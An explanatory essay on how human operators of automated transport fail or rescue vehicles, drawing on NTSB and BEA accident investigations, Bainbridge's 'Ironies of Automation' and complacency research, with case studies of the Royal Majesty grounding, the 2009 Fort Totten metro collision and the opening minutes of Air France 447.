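# Human operators of automated transport as weak point and rescuer: what accident investigations show

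## What safety boards do, and what it means to be out of the loop

Automation in transport is machinery that does part of the steering, navigating, braking or lookout that people once did themselves. Autopilots hold an airliner's course and height, train control systems set speeds and keep trains apart, and some cars steer themselves within a lane. Most of these vehicles still have a person responsible for them, such as a pilot, driver, ship's watch officer or train operator. That person is the vehicle's operator, whether steering or only monitoring. The operator is usually also the fallback, the person or system that must act when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

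Investigators have repeatedly found operators who could not do that job when it was needed, and have also found operators who saved a vehicle that no automatic system could have saved. Much of the detailed evidence on both comes from safety boards, which are official bodies that investigate transport accidents to prevent future ones and do not assign legal blame.

### How a safety board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US federal agency that Congress charged with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country, along with significant events on railways, roads, transit lines, waterways and pipelines and in commercial spaceflight. Its independence matters because it often has to examine how an agency of the Department of Transportation contributed to an accident. One of those agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes the aviation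 rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. The NTSB cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to adopt a recommendation, and it does not investigate crimes, as the trade magazine Airways explains in *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*.

The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* divides an investigation into five overlapping stages: notification and the decision to investigate, fact gathering on site, analysis and the determination of probable cause, acceptance of a final report, and advocacy for the recommendations. During fact gathering, the board draws on outside expertise through its party system. The FAA is by law a party to every aviation investigation, and the board chooses the others for their technical knowledge. No one in a legal or litigation position may take part, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. Each investigative group's chairman writes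 a factual report, the parties check its accuracy, and the board places it in a public docket. The parties may then propose their own findings, but the NTSB (2024) alone analyses the facts, and its five members vote on the probable cause.

The arrangement has an obvious weakness because a manufacturer's engineers may help gather the evidence about their employer's product. In *Safety in the Skies*, a study for RAND, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) urged the board to strengthen the party process and write a fuller statement of causes.

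US reports distinguish the probable cause of an accident from contributing factors. Some other countries' boards list only contributing factors. The NTSB regards its recommendations as the most important product of an investigation. They may address hazards that had no direct part in the probable cause, and the board can issue them before it finishes the investigation.

A safety board's finding of cause can extend far beyond the people at the controls. On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. A year later, the NTSB announced its conclusions in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), which cited failures of airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA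 and the Army. The probable cause included the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to the runway approaches. The contributing factors included the limits of collision avoidance technology and the Army's lack of a robust safety management system, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

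The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, explained this way of working in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision over the Potomac* (2026). She told the meeting that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence." She drew on the psychologist James Reason, who held that several defences must fail before an error leads to an accident, and on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who sees error as a symptom of a system that needs redesign.

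Homendy's best evidence was the board's own history with "see and avoid", the principle that pilots watch for other aircraft and steer clear of them. A 1969 collision near Shelbyville, Indiana, killed 83 people, and within months the board held a hearing on midair collisions and called for a collision avoidance system in all civil aircraft. In 2019 two floatplanes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing six, and the board again found the cause in the limits of see and avoid. The Washington collision came later. An investigator who looked no further than the crews each time would have found three separate lapses of attention and no common hazard to remove. Homendy also quoted Steve Wallace, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, who had learned from NTSB investigators to treat finding a human error as the start of the work, and to keep looking until it was clear what had to change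 to prevent a repeat.

That is a rule for preventing accidents more than a theory of what causes them. An error can result from a badly placed route and still be one of the causes of a collision. The board accepts this in practice, since its final report on the Washington collision also cited errors by air traffic controllers, according to the university news service Medill on the Hill. A good explanation also doesn't guarantee that the problem will be fixed. The investigation produced 75 findings and 50 recommendations, and six months after the board adopted them, its chair was still pressing for action in a *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026).

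### Bainbridge's ironies

When an operator fails to step in after automation fails, the board's rule means investigators must ask what made stepping in so hard. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had given a general answer four decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper mainly covers process industries, where operators monitor production from a control room, but includes some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

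She begins with the designer, who may think the operator unreliable and inefficient and try to design the operator out. But designers make errors too, and these become operating problems. Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and designers may have given little thought to the support the operator needs to do them. The two typical tasks are checking that the automation is working and taking over when it is not.

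Taking over requires manual skill, and physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the judgement of how much to do and when. An experienced process operator changes a setting with as few actions as possible and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An expert who has spent long enough monitoring may handle the plant like a novice, and will have trouble telling whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

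Knowledge fades in much the same way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

An operator also needs to understand what the system is currently doing, which takes time. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act suddenly doesn't have that time, and so acts on very little information.

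Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happened. An automatic alarm can replace the watch, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also mask a fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Whatever the display, an operator asked to check a computer's decisions can judge only whether the results look acceptable, because designers install the computer to decide faster and use more variables than a person can.

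The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice, though she noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically, but an aircraft in flight cannot shut down. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

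This argument is based on a few small studies, and Bainbridge did not report how often operators fail at a takeover. But her premises about skill, memory and attention can each be tested, and later researchers studied them.

### What an operator loses

The loop in "out of the loop" is the control loop, in which an operator observes, decides, acts and observes the result. Operators are out of the loop when, after monitoring rather than controlling, they no longer have the understanding or skill to take over well. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They explained the problem largely through situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud,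 Delorme and Berberian, 2017) adopts their definition of being out of the loop as the loss of one or more of these levels.

Endsley and Kiris had participants make navigation decisions for a car journey, some with the help of an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend a decision. Across five conditions, the program's role ranged from none, through advice and shared control, to making all the decisions. Then the expert system failed and the participants had to decide alone. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had been deciding for themselves, and had lower situation awareness. Intermediate levels of automation had smaller effects. Participants in the fully automated condition could still report the basic facts, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was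 the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

Their result concerns lost understanding, but "out of the loop" also describes losses of attention and manual skill, which have different causes. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list failing vigilance, excessive trust in the computer, reduced situation awareness and the decay of manual skill. Vigilance and trust both affect attention.

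Attention lapses partly because of time on watch, as in Mackworth's experiments. Automation complacency is a separate problem in which people monitor an automated system too little because it has been reliable. (A working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization that reviewed accident reports uses a related term, automation dependency, for accepting what automation does without adequately checking it.) Gouraud and colleagues describe the classic experiment, which Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993. Non-pilots did a simulated flight task in which they had to keep on track, manage fuel and watch the engine instruments for faults. When they watched the instruments themselves, they caught over 70% of the faults. When automation watched the instruments and they only had to catch the faults it missed, while still doing the other two tasks by hand, they caught substantially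 fewer. They showed no such decline when supervising the automation was their only task.

On this evidence, complacency comes from how people divide their attention when other work competes for it, which complicates the usual picture of a bored operator nodding off. Moving attention away from something that almost never fails is fairly sensible until it fails. Boredom also has an effect. In a simulator study by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, which Gouraud and colleagues also review, pilots' minds wandered more under higher automation when they had no interaction with the system, and they did not use the free time to plan the flight ahead.

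Removing automation to improve operators' understanding can make their performance worse. Kaber and Endsley had thirty students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. The experiment used ten levels of automation, with sudden one-minute returns to manual control. The students cleared the most boxes when they worked out the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry out the actions. They cleared fewer when they shared the strategy with the computer, and they missed the most boxes under fully manual control.

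We can't learn much about lost skill from ten-minute trials with students, because nobody forgets how to do a task in that time. The evidence has to come from people who have worked with automation for months or years, and accident investigations are one source of it.

These findings undermine the belief that a machine can take over part of a person's work and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers call this belief the substitution myth, a term that *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) still uses. An operator who supervises a system that very rarely fails has a different job from one who controls it. The supervisor has few interventions to make, but a great deal depends on each.

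### The case for the operator

None of this shows that a vehicle would be safer with nobody in charge. Trained people handle situations that designers did not foresee and so could not program a response to. Bainbridge noted that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants rely on operators to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then count on them for intelligence. She concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it.

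Automation can also help operators plan. Bainbridge reviewed a study by Gunnar Johannsen and William Rouse, in which pilots reported more planning under autopilot when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they no longer had to fly by hand while they thought. They reported less depth of planning in abnormal environmental conditions, which the autopilot was presumably handling. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea into a criticism of her own discipline and its reliance on training, procedures, design and still more automation as remedies.

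Accident files alone give a lopsided view of this dispute, because boards open most of their investigations after something has gone badly wrong. A crew that notices a fault and corrects it leaves little to investigate. The files are much more useful for learning what a particular operator faced. Four questions help with this in any case, whether it ended in a wreck or a rescue: did the operator have the information, the time, the skill and the authority to act?

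Information includes whether the operator could tell what the automation was doing and whether the fault showed while it could still be controlled, as well as whether a reading was on a display. Time has to be long enough for someone who was monitoring to work out again what is happening, which may take far longer than pressing a button. Skill means the ability to handle the particular failure on the day, and a licence earned years earlier is weak evidence of it.

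An operator's authority over automation depends on the rules about who may overrule what, and on whether an override works when the operator attempts it. It also depends on supervision. At one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, the night-shift operators would turn the automation off and run the process by hand unless managers stayed on site.

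## A cruise ship in 1995 and a metro train in 2009, where the automation failed unnoticed

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in clear weather and calm seas, and its officers believed they were in the shipping lanes about 17 nautical miles further east. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. On the afternoon of 22 June 2009, a Washington metro train running under automatic control hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train.

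The automation on both vehicles kept running and stayed in control. The ship's autopilot steered accurately by a false position, and the metro's control system sent a train at full speed into a section of track that it had wrongly registered as empty. The ship's officers had more than a day to notice the fault, while the train's operator had a few seconds.

### A loose cable

The Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, at noon on 9 June. The navigator had tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" condition. At about 12:30 he compared the positions from the ship's two receivers, one using GPS satellites and the other, Loran-C, using radio stations on land. They agreed to within about a mile. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs what happened next from an automatic log on the bridge, which recorded course and speed from the GPS receiver.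 The satellite data first dropped out at 12:52, recovered briefly, and was lost permanently just before 13:12.

The cable to the GPS antenna had come away from its connector. It ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. Investigators could not determine what had pulled it loose.

Without satellite signals, the receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate does not account for wind or current pushing the ship sideways. The autopilot steered to remove any difference between the position it received and a programmed track, so with a true position it would have corrected for sideways drift. Because the dead-reckoned position never showed any drift, the autopilot did not correct for it.

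An east-northeasterly wind averaging about 16 knots was pushing the ship towards Nantucket. The NTSB estimated that the current from such a wind could carry the ship about 8 miles in a day, and the wind on its tall superstructure added to the drift. By the time the ship grounded, at 22:25 on 10 June, the error had reached about 17 miles. The board wrote that the crew had failed to detect the problem for more than 34 hours, roughly the whole voyage. According to the automatic log, the final loss of satellite data came about 33 hours before the grounding. The error therefore grew by an average of half a mile an hour, too slowly for anyone on the bridge to feel.

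The autopilot accepted the bad position because two manufacturers had made different assumptions. Raytheon, which built the receiver, labelled its output as GPS data even during dead reckoning, but set a separate marker to "invalid". STN Atlas, which built the autopilot, had not programmed the autopilot to read that marker. Its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields, stop transmitting or keep repeating the same position. Instead, the autopilot received a believable position that changed smoothly. The industry's data standard offered no agreed way to identify dead reckoning from a receiver of this type. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that STN Atlas should have made its autopilot check the marker, since the company claimed compatibility with the standard that included the marker.

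The receiver did give a warning. It chirped for one second, much like a wristwatch alarm, and for the rest of the voyage its screen, about three inches high, showed "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main bridge console, so the officer on watch probably didn't hear the chirps. The installer had left the receiver's connection for a loud external alarm unused.

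A second warning system could not have detected the error. The autopilot continuously calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. This check was sensible while the receiver was using satellites. Once the receiver also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed almost exactly while the ship moved further off course. A separate alarm for leaving the programmed track also failed because it relied on the position from the receiver.

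### The officers' explanations

All the officers testified that they knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen the letters on earlier voyages. All said they had not seen them on this one, although they went to the receiver every hour to copy its coordinates onto a paper chart. This hourly copying had the same weakness as Bainbridge's written logs. The captain required it as a check on the automation, but the autopilot used the same receiver, so the plotted positions were bound to agree with the electronic map.

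The Loran-C receiver was close by and, at the site of the grounding, showed the ship's true position. The second officer treated it as a backup to use only if the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to believe if the Loran-C was working, because the ship had probably drifted more than ten miles by then. The NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C had malfunctioned and concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked the positions.

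As the ship approached the coast, buoys offered the officers better evidence of its position than any instrument on the bridge. The first buoy in the Boston shipping lanes, known as BA, was due in the early evening. At about 18:45 the chief officer detected an object on radar at the time, bearing and distance he expected. He could not see it in the glare of the setting sun, but it matched the buoy's position on the electronic map, so he took it to be BA. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 15 miles from BA. The ship had drifted to a place where, by coincidence, this buoy appeared almost exactly where BA should have been. When the captain telephoned, the chief officer told him that the ship had passed BA and that he had detected it on radar. The captain did not ask whether anyone had seen it.

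The second officer took over at 20:00. He had joined the ship on 1 May and had been standing watches alone for less than three weeks. Soon afterwards, he reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light to port, and both lookouts soon reported several high red lights on the same side. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the ship lanes about 30 miles away. The second officer acknowledged both reports but took no action. He did not mention the lights when the captain visited the bridge a little later.

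At about 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position far outside the shipping lanes. The fishermen later said they had wanted to warn the ship that it was in an unusual place. The NTSB did not blame the second officer for failing to answer, because the calls sounded routine, were mixed with conversation in Portuguese, and gave a position about 17 miles from where he thought he was.

The second officer never saw the next buoy, BB, but when the captain telephoned at about 21:45 to ask about it, he said that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy. The captain came to the bridge, asked again and got the same answer. He looked at the chart and the electronic map, which both showed the ship on its track, and left at about 22:10. A few minutes later, a lookout reported blue and white water dead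 ahead. The second officer acknowledged the report, and the ship passed through the water.

At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered to port and then to starboard. The second officer switched to manual steering, and the captain ran to the bridge and turned on the other radar, set to the 12-mile range. It showed Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered full right rudder, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

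The officers also had an echo sounder, which measures the depth of water under the hull. Its alarm was normally set to 3 metres, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. At the usual setting, the alarm would have sounded several times, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The officers missed the letters on the small screen because they had stopped checking it. Dismissing the lights and the absent buoy was a different kind of error, since the lookouts had reported what they saw and the second officer gave it less weight than the map. Psychologists call this second tendency automation bias, a preference for what an automated aid indicates even when there is evidence against it. The NTSB considered it a possible explanation for both officers' decisions and wrote that the watch officers were, in effect, "sailing the map display". Findings about attention don't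 fully explain the second officer's false answers to the captain, which gave the captain apparent confirmation based on the second officer's faith in the GPS.

The crew had also learned from experience to rely on the wrong warning. The GPS signal had often become unreliable for a few minutes at a time, which the crew called "chopping". When this happened, the electronic map jumped about and the autopilot's loud alarm usually sounded, so the officers came to expect an obvious disturbance whenever the GPS was in trouble. In February 1995 the cruise line moved the antenna to reduce the chopping, and complaints fell. On the June voyage, the officers saw no jumping map and heard no alarm, so past experience gave them no reason to doubt the position. The NTSB called their reliance on the alarm a possible case of "primary/backup inversion", a term from a 1980 paper by Wiener and Curry for when crews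 come to treat a backup warning as their main source of information.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately in it, deficiencies in its design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. It listed weak international standards for training and equipment as contributing factors. STN Atlas had offered classroom and simulator training, but the cruise line had not bought it, and the second officer learned the system on the job over three weeks. The board asked manufacturers for alarms that continue until someone silences them, and for systems that compare independent position receivers. Either could have exposed the fault even if the officers had been no more vigilant. The autopilot received the Loran-C position throughout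 the voyage, but its designers had not made it compare that position with the GPS position.

### A train that disappeared

The Washington metro detected trains by dividing its track into sections, each with an electrical circuit. A transmitter sent a coded signal into the rails at one end of the section, and a receiver picked it up at the other. A train's wheels diverted the signal, so the system treated a section as empty if the signal arrived and occupied if it didn't. The design was supposed to be fail-safe, because a broken transmitter would also remove the signal, and trains would stop unnecessarily rather than collide.

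According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the transmitter of a track circuit near Fort Totten produced an unwanted oscillation that reached the receiver through the equipment racks instead of the rails and imitated the real signal. On 16 and 17 June 2009, workers had replaced a component of that circuit with one from another manufacturer. Technicians then had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% for the circuit to reliably register an empty track. The new setting was within the equipment's design limits, but it made the false signal strong enough for the circuit to register the track as empty even with a train on it.

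Over the next five days, the system failed to detect almost every train that crossed the section. An undetected train received no speed command, which its onboard equipment treated as an order to stop. A train moving fast enough could still roll into the next section, where the system would detect it again. Each failure set off an alarm at the control centre that then cancelled itself. The controllers were receiving about 3,000 such alarms a week from around the network, and another 5,000 for sections that registered as occupied when no train was present. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to recognise the danger.

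On the afternoon of the accident, train 214 approached the faulty section close behind another train. Its operator was driving manually, against the metro's rules, because he did not trust the automatic mode to stop properly at stations. He was going about 25 mph, though the system allowed 45 mph, because he expected to have to stop soon. At that speed, the train came to rest entirely inside the faulty section, where the system no longer detected it. The operator saw his authorised speed fall to zero, assumed that the train ahead was the reason, and waited.

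Train 112 was following in automatic mode, in which the control system handled acceleration and braking while the operator monitored. It had already stopped once, correctly, while train 214 was still detectable. At 4:57:20 pm, with the track ahead now registering as empty, the system sent it a 55 mph speed command, and the train began to accelerate by itself. The collision cut power to the electrified rail 48 seconds later.

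### How many seconds she had

For most of those 48 seconds, the operator of train 112 had no sign that anything was wrong. A curve and a fence hid the train in front. During the earlier stop, she had told passengers that there was a train ahead, which she must have inferred, because she could not have seen it. When her own train started again, it was natural to infer that the other had moved on. She had been a train operator for only a few months but had regularly worked the line at rush hour, when trains often stopped and restarted.

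The NTSB later placed two similar trains on the same track at the same time of day. Part of the stationary train became visible from the cab of the second at about 1,180 feet, and its whole rear, including both red marker lights, at 470 feet. The board gave distances because train 112 had no data recorder. At 55 mph, a train covers 1,180 feet in about fifteen seconds and 470 feet in about six.

The operator could not have stopped her train in six seconds. The NTSB calculated that if she had pressed the emergency brake the instant the rear of the train ahead was fully visible, she would still have hit it at about 24 mph. A three-second delay would have raised the impact speed to about 44 mph. The damage to the cars indicated a collision at about 49 mph. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed in but could not determine how quickly she had reacted.

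It is harder to judge whether she could have stopped after her first, partial view of the train. The board's figures imply that a train travelling at 55 mph needed roughly 580 feet to stop, assuming constant braking. She would have reached that point about seven seconds after her first glimpse. In that time she had to recognise part of a train on a curve, work out that it was stationary and on her own track, realise that the automatic system was not going to brake, and press the button. An operator expecting a stopped train might have managed this, but one who had always known the system to stop for trains ahead would probably have needed at least some of those seconds to believe what she was seeing. The NTSB concluded that there was not enough time to stop once train 214 was in full view, and did not list her actions in the probable cause or the contributing factors.

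The probable cause was the failure of the track circuit equipment, together with the transit authority's failure to adopt a test that would have found it. In 2005 the metro had two near-collisions near Rosslyn station after another circuit failed to detect a train. Stored data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been failing to detect trains since at least 1988. Engineers developed a better test in response to the near-collisions, but none of the technicians whom the NTSB interviewed after Fort Totten had heard of it.

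In both cases people trusted a machine that had failed silently, but the ship's officers had more ways to discover the failure. They could have checked Loran-C, the echo sounder, a longer radar range and their own lookouts, and any one of these might have revealed the error. They also knew how to navigate without the electronic map and could switch off the autopilot at any time. The train operator's only independent source of information was the view through the windscreen. She had the authority to brake and apparently did, but the information came too late. Better watchkeeping could have prevented the ship's accident, even with the bad cable and the poorly designed alarms. Reliably preventing the train accident would have required repairing the track circuit or making the control system treat a train's disappearance between sections as a fault.

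### Watching for a failure that rarely comes

In both reports, the NTSB cited *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which describes the classic laboratory experiments on complacency, with 40 people in all. The researchers mainly varied how consistent the automation was over four 30-minute sessions. The automatic routine always caught the same percentage of faults for some participants, while for others the percentage alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the faults it missed.

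An earlier report by the same team, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, details what appears to be the first of these experiments. Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 watched four gauges whose pointers sometimes drifted away from the centre. Each ten-minute block contained 16 such faults. The high-reliability routine caught 14 of them and the low-reliability routine caught nine. When the routine missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel management, but warned them that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

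In the first block, the constant and variable groups did not differ significantly. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80% of the faults the routine missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off to imitate a complete failure. The constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group, although both had done equally well when they monitored the gauges manually during training.

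The level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People neglected a routine that missed seven faults in 16 about as much as one that missed two. This doesn't fit the usual account, that people relax because a machine has proved reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested instead that people form an early judgement of a system that behaves consistently and then stop revising it. But each of the two constant subgroups had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

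Another experiment in the same report, also with 24 young adults, measured more directly how much people notice while a machine works. It automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time, and the automation occasionally made small mistakes. When asked afterwards, participants reported 50% of the mistakes in tracking, 40% in watching the gauges and only 25% in managing fuel. Ten minutes of automation had reduced their awareness of what was going on, but they performed the tasks as well as before when they took them back.

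These experiments resemble the Royal Majesty case more than Fort Totten. The green light that stayed on during a missed fault is a fair model of an electronic map that kept showing the ship on its track, and the officers had duties besides checking the GPS receiver. Chopping complicates the comparison, because the GPS had been inconsistent. Varying reliability made people more watchful in the laboratory, but nearly every bad spell on the ship came with an alarm, so the officers had no practice in finding a fault without one.

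At Fort Totten the train operator could not see the fault until the last few seconds, while participants in the experiments could see a drifting pointer if they looked. The decline that Parasuraman and colleagues found also depended on competing tasks, and the accident report identifies none that was occupying her as she approached the curve. Trust may have slowed her interpretation of what she saw, but experiments about neglected gauges are weak evidence for that. They are more relevant when other tasks compete for a person's attention.

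None of this work reproduces a trained crew's job. The participants had about ten minutes of practice, risked nothing by failing, and faced several faults that the automation missed in every session, whereas a ship's officer may meet one silent navigation failure in a career. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could limit performance even with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they had not tested this. Professional experience does not seem to remove the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. In a simulation that Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman reported in 2001, professional air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they monitored passively than when they controlled the traffic themselves.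 Such studies can show that skilled people monitor less well under some conditions, but not how often a ship's crew would miss a cue such as the lights of Nantucket.

### Manual driving, and the return of automatic operation

After the collision, the metro's engineers developed a test for the unwanted oscillation and found it in the transmitters of 208 track circuits. In 82 of them it had also reached the receiver, and eight circuits needed correction to bring it below the authority's safety threshold. The NTSB considered correcting the worst cases insufficient and recommended removing all circuit modules of that generation from service. It had already asked for a system that would raise an alert as soon as the track circuits stopped detecting a train. The existing tool analyzed stored data, so it could identify a bad circuit only after it had failed to detect a train. The metro began running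 the tool twice a day while work continued on a real-time version.

The metro also put its operators back in control of acceleration and braking. The NTSB pointed out that the faulty circuit failed to detect trains in either mode, and that a manual operator received the same speed commands as the automatic system. Manual control did let an operator go more slowly than the system allowed, as the operator of train 214 had done. At 35 mph, with the same rate of braking, train 112 could have stopped in about 235 feet, half the distance at which the rear of train 214 came into full view. But slow driving had also left train 214 stranded in the faulty section, which a faster train might have rolled through.

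Manual driving lasted for more than fifteen years, and operators made errors of their own, including running trains past the end of the platform or through red signals. The metro restored automatic operation on the Red Line, where the collision had happened, in December 2024 and extended it to the other lines in 2025. Managers said it would make the service smoother and more punctual and reduce overruns. These are good reasons to automate the driving, but they don't address the hazard at Fort Totten, where the train followed its speed commands exactly. Preventing another such collision still depends on the track equipment, because an operator coming round the same curve at 55 mph would have no more time than before.

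## Air France 447 in 2009, when the autopilot handed control back without warning

The automation on the Royal Majesty and on train 112 kept operating on false information. On Air France flight 447, the automation detected that its information was unreliable and stopped flying the aircraft. In the early hours of 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard when ice crystals probably blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet in darkness and cloud. An alarm sounded as it disconnected, but the crew had no earlier warning. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing everyone aboard.

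Investigators from the French safety board, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), waited almost two years for the flight recorders, which lay 3,900 metres down on the ocean floor. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) used them to time most of the flight's last minutes to the second.

### Stalls and flight-envelope protection

A wing lifts an aircraft by meeting the air at a slight angle, called the angle of attack. A larger angle gives more lift up to a critical point, beyond which the airflow breaks away from the top of the wing and the lift falls. This is called a stall, and it can happen even with the engines at full power. To recover, the pilot lowers the nose to reduce the angle, and the aircraft loses height as it gains speed.

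The angle of attack differs from pitch, which is how far the nose points above or below the horizon. An aircraft falling steeply with its nose slightly raised meets the air largely from below, so its angle of attack is much larger than its pitch. The A330 showed the pilots of flight 447 their pitch but not their angle of attack.

On an A330, the pilot moves a small side-stick and computers calculate how far to move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers also keep the angle of attack below the stall, even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. This is part of flight-envelope protection, which is named after the range of speeds, heights and angles in which the aircraft can fly safely. The protection requires reliable airspeed readings. If the readings disagree too much or drop too suddenly, the computers switch to a reduced mode called alternate law. They then no longer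 prevent a stall, and the pilot gets only a warning, with a voice repeating "stall" followed by a cricket sound.

One fault could therefore remove the autopilot and the stall protection together. On Flight 447 this happened at cruising speed, where an increase of only about 1.5 degrees in the A330's angle of attack is enough to set off the stall warning.

### From 02:10:05 to 02:14:28

The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit to rest just before 02:02 Universal Time. The co-pilot flying from the right-hand seat was 32 and had 2,936 hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The co-pilot monitoring from the left-hand seat was 37 and had 6,547 hours, 4,479 of them on it. At about 02:08 they turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather they had seen on the radar, and slowed slightly.

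The A330 measures its speed with three heated tubes, called Pitot probes, that face into the airflow. Ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them, and the speed reading then falls sharply until the probe clears, usually within a minute or two. At 02:10:05, after two of the three readings had dropped, the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to alternate law. Automatic thrust control disconnected a few seconds later.

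The co-pilot in the right seat said, "I have the controls." A gust had tipped the aircraft to the right, and he countered the roll with large movements of the stick. He also pulled the nose up to a pitch of 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The BEA simulated the same seconds without his inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed its pitch or height.

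The stall warning sounded twice between 02:10:10 and 02:10:14, each time for less than a second. It should have lasted longer, but the computers set its threshold partly from the aircraft's speed, and the iced probes gave speed readings so low that the threshold rose sharply and the warning stopped.

At 02:10:16 the monitoring pilot said they had lost the speeds, and then named alternate law. He noticed that the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At about 02:10:36 the speed on the left-hand display became correct again after being wrong for 29 seconds. It read 223 knots, about 50 knots less than when the autopilot disconnected. By 02:10:49 the roll was under control and the pitch was down to about 6 degrees. Lowering the nose further would have begun to restore the lost speed.

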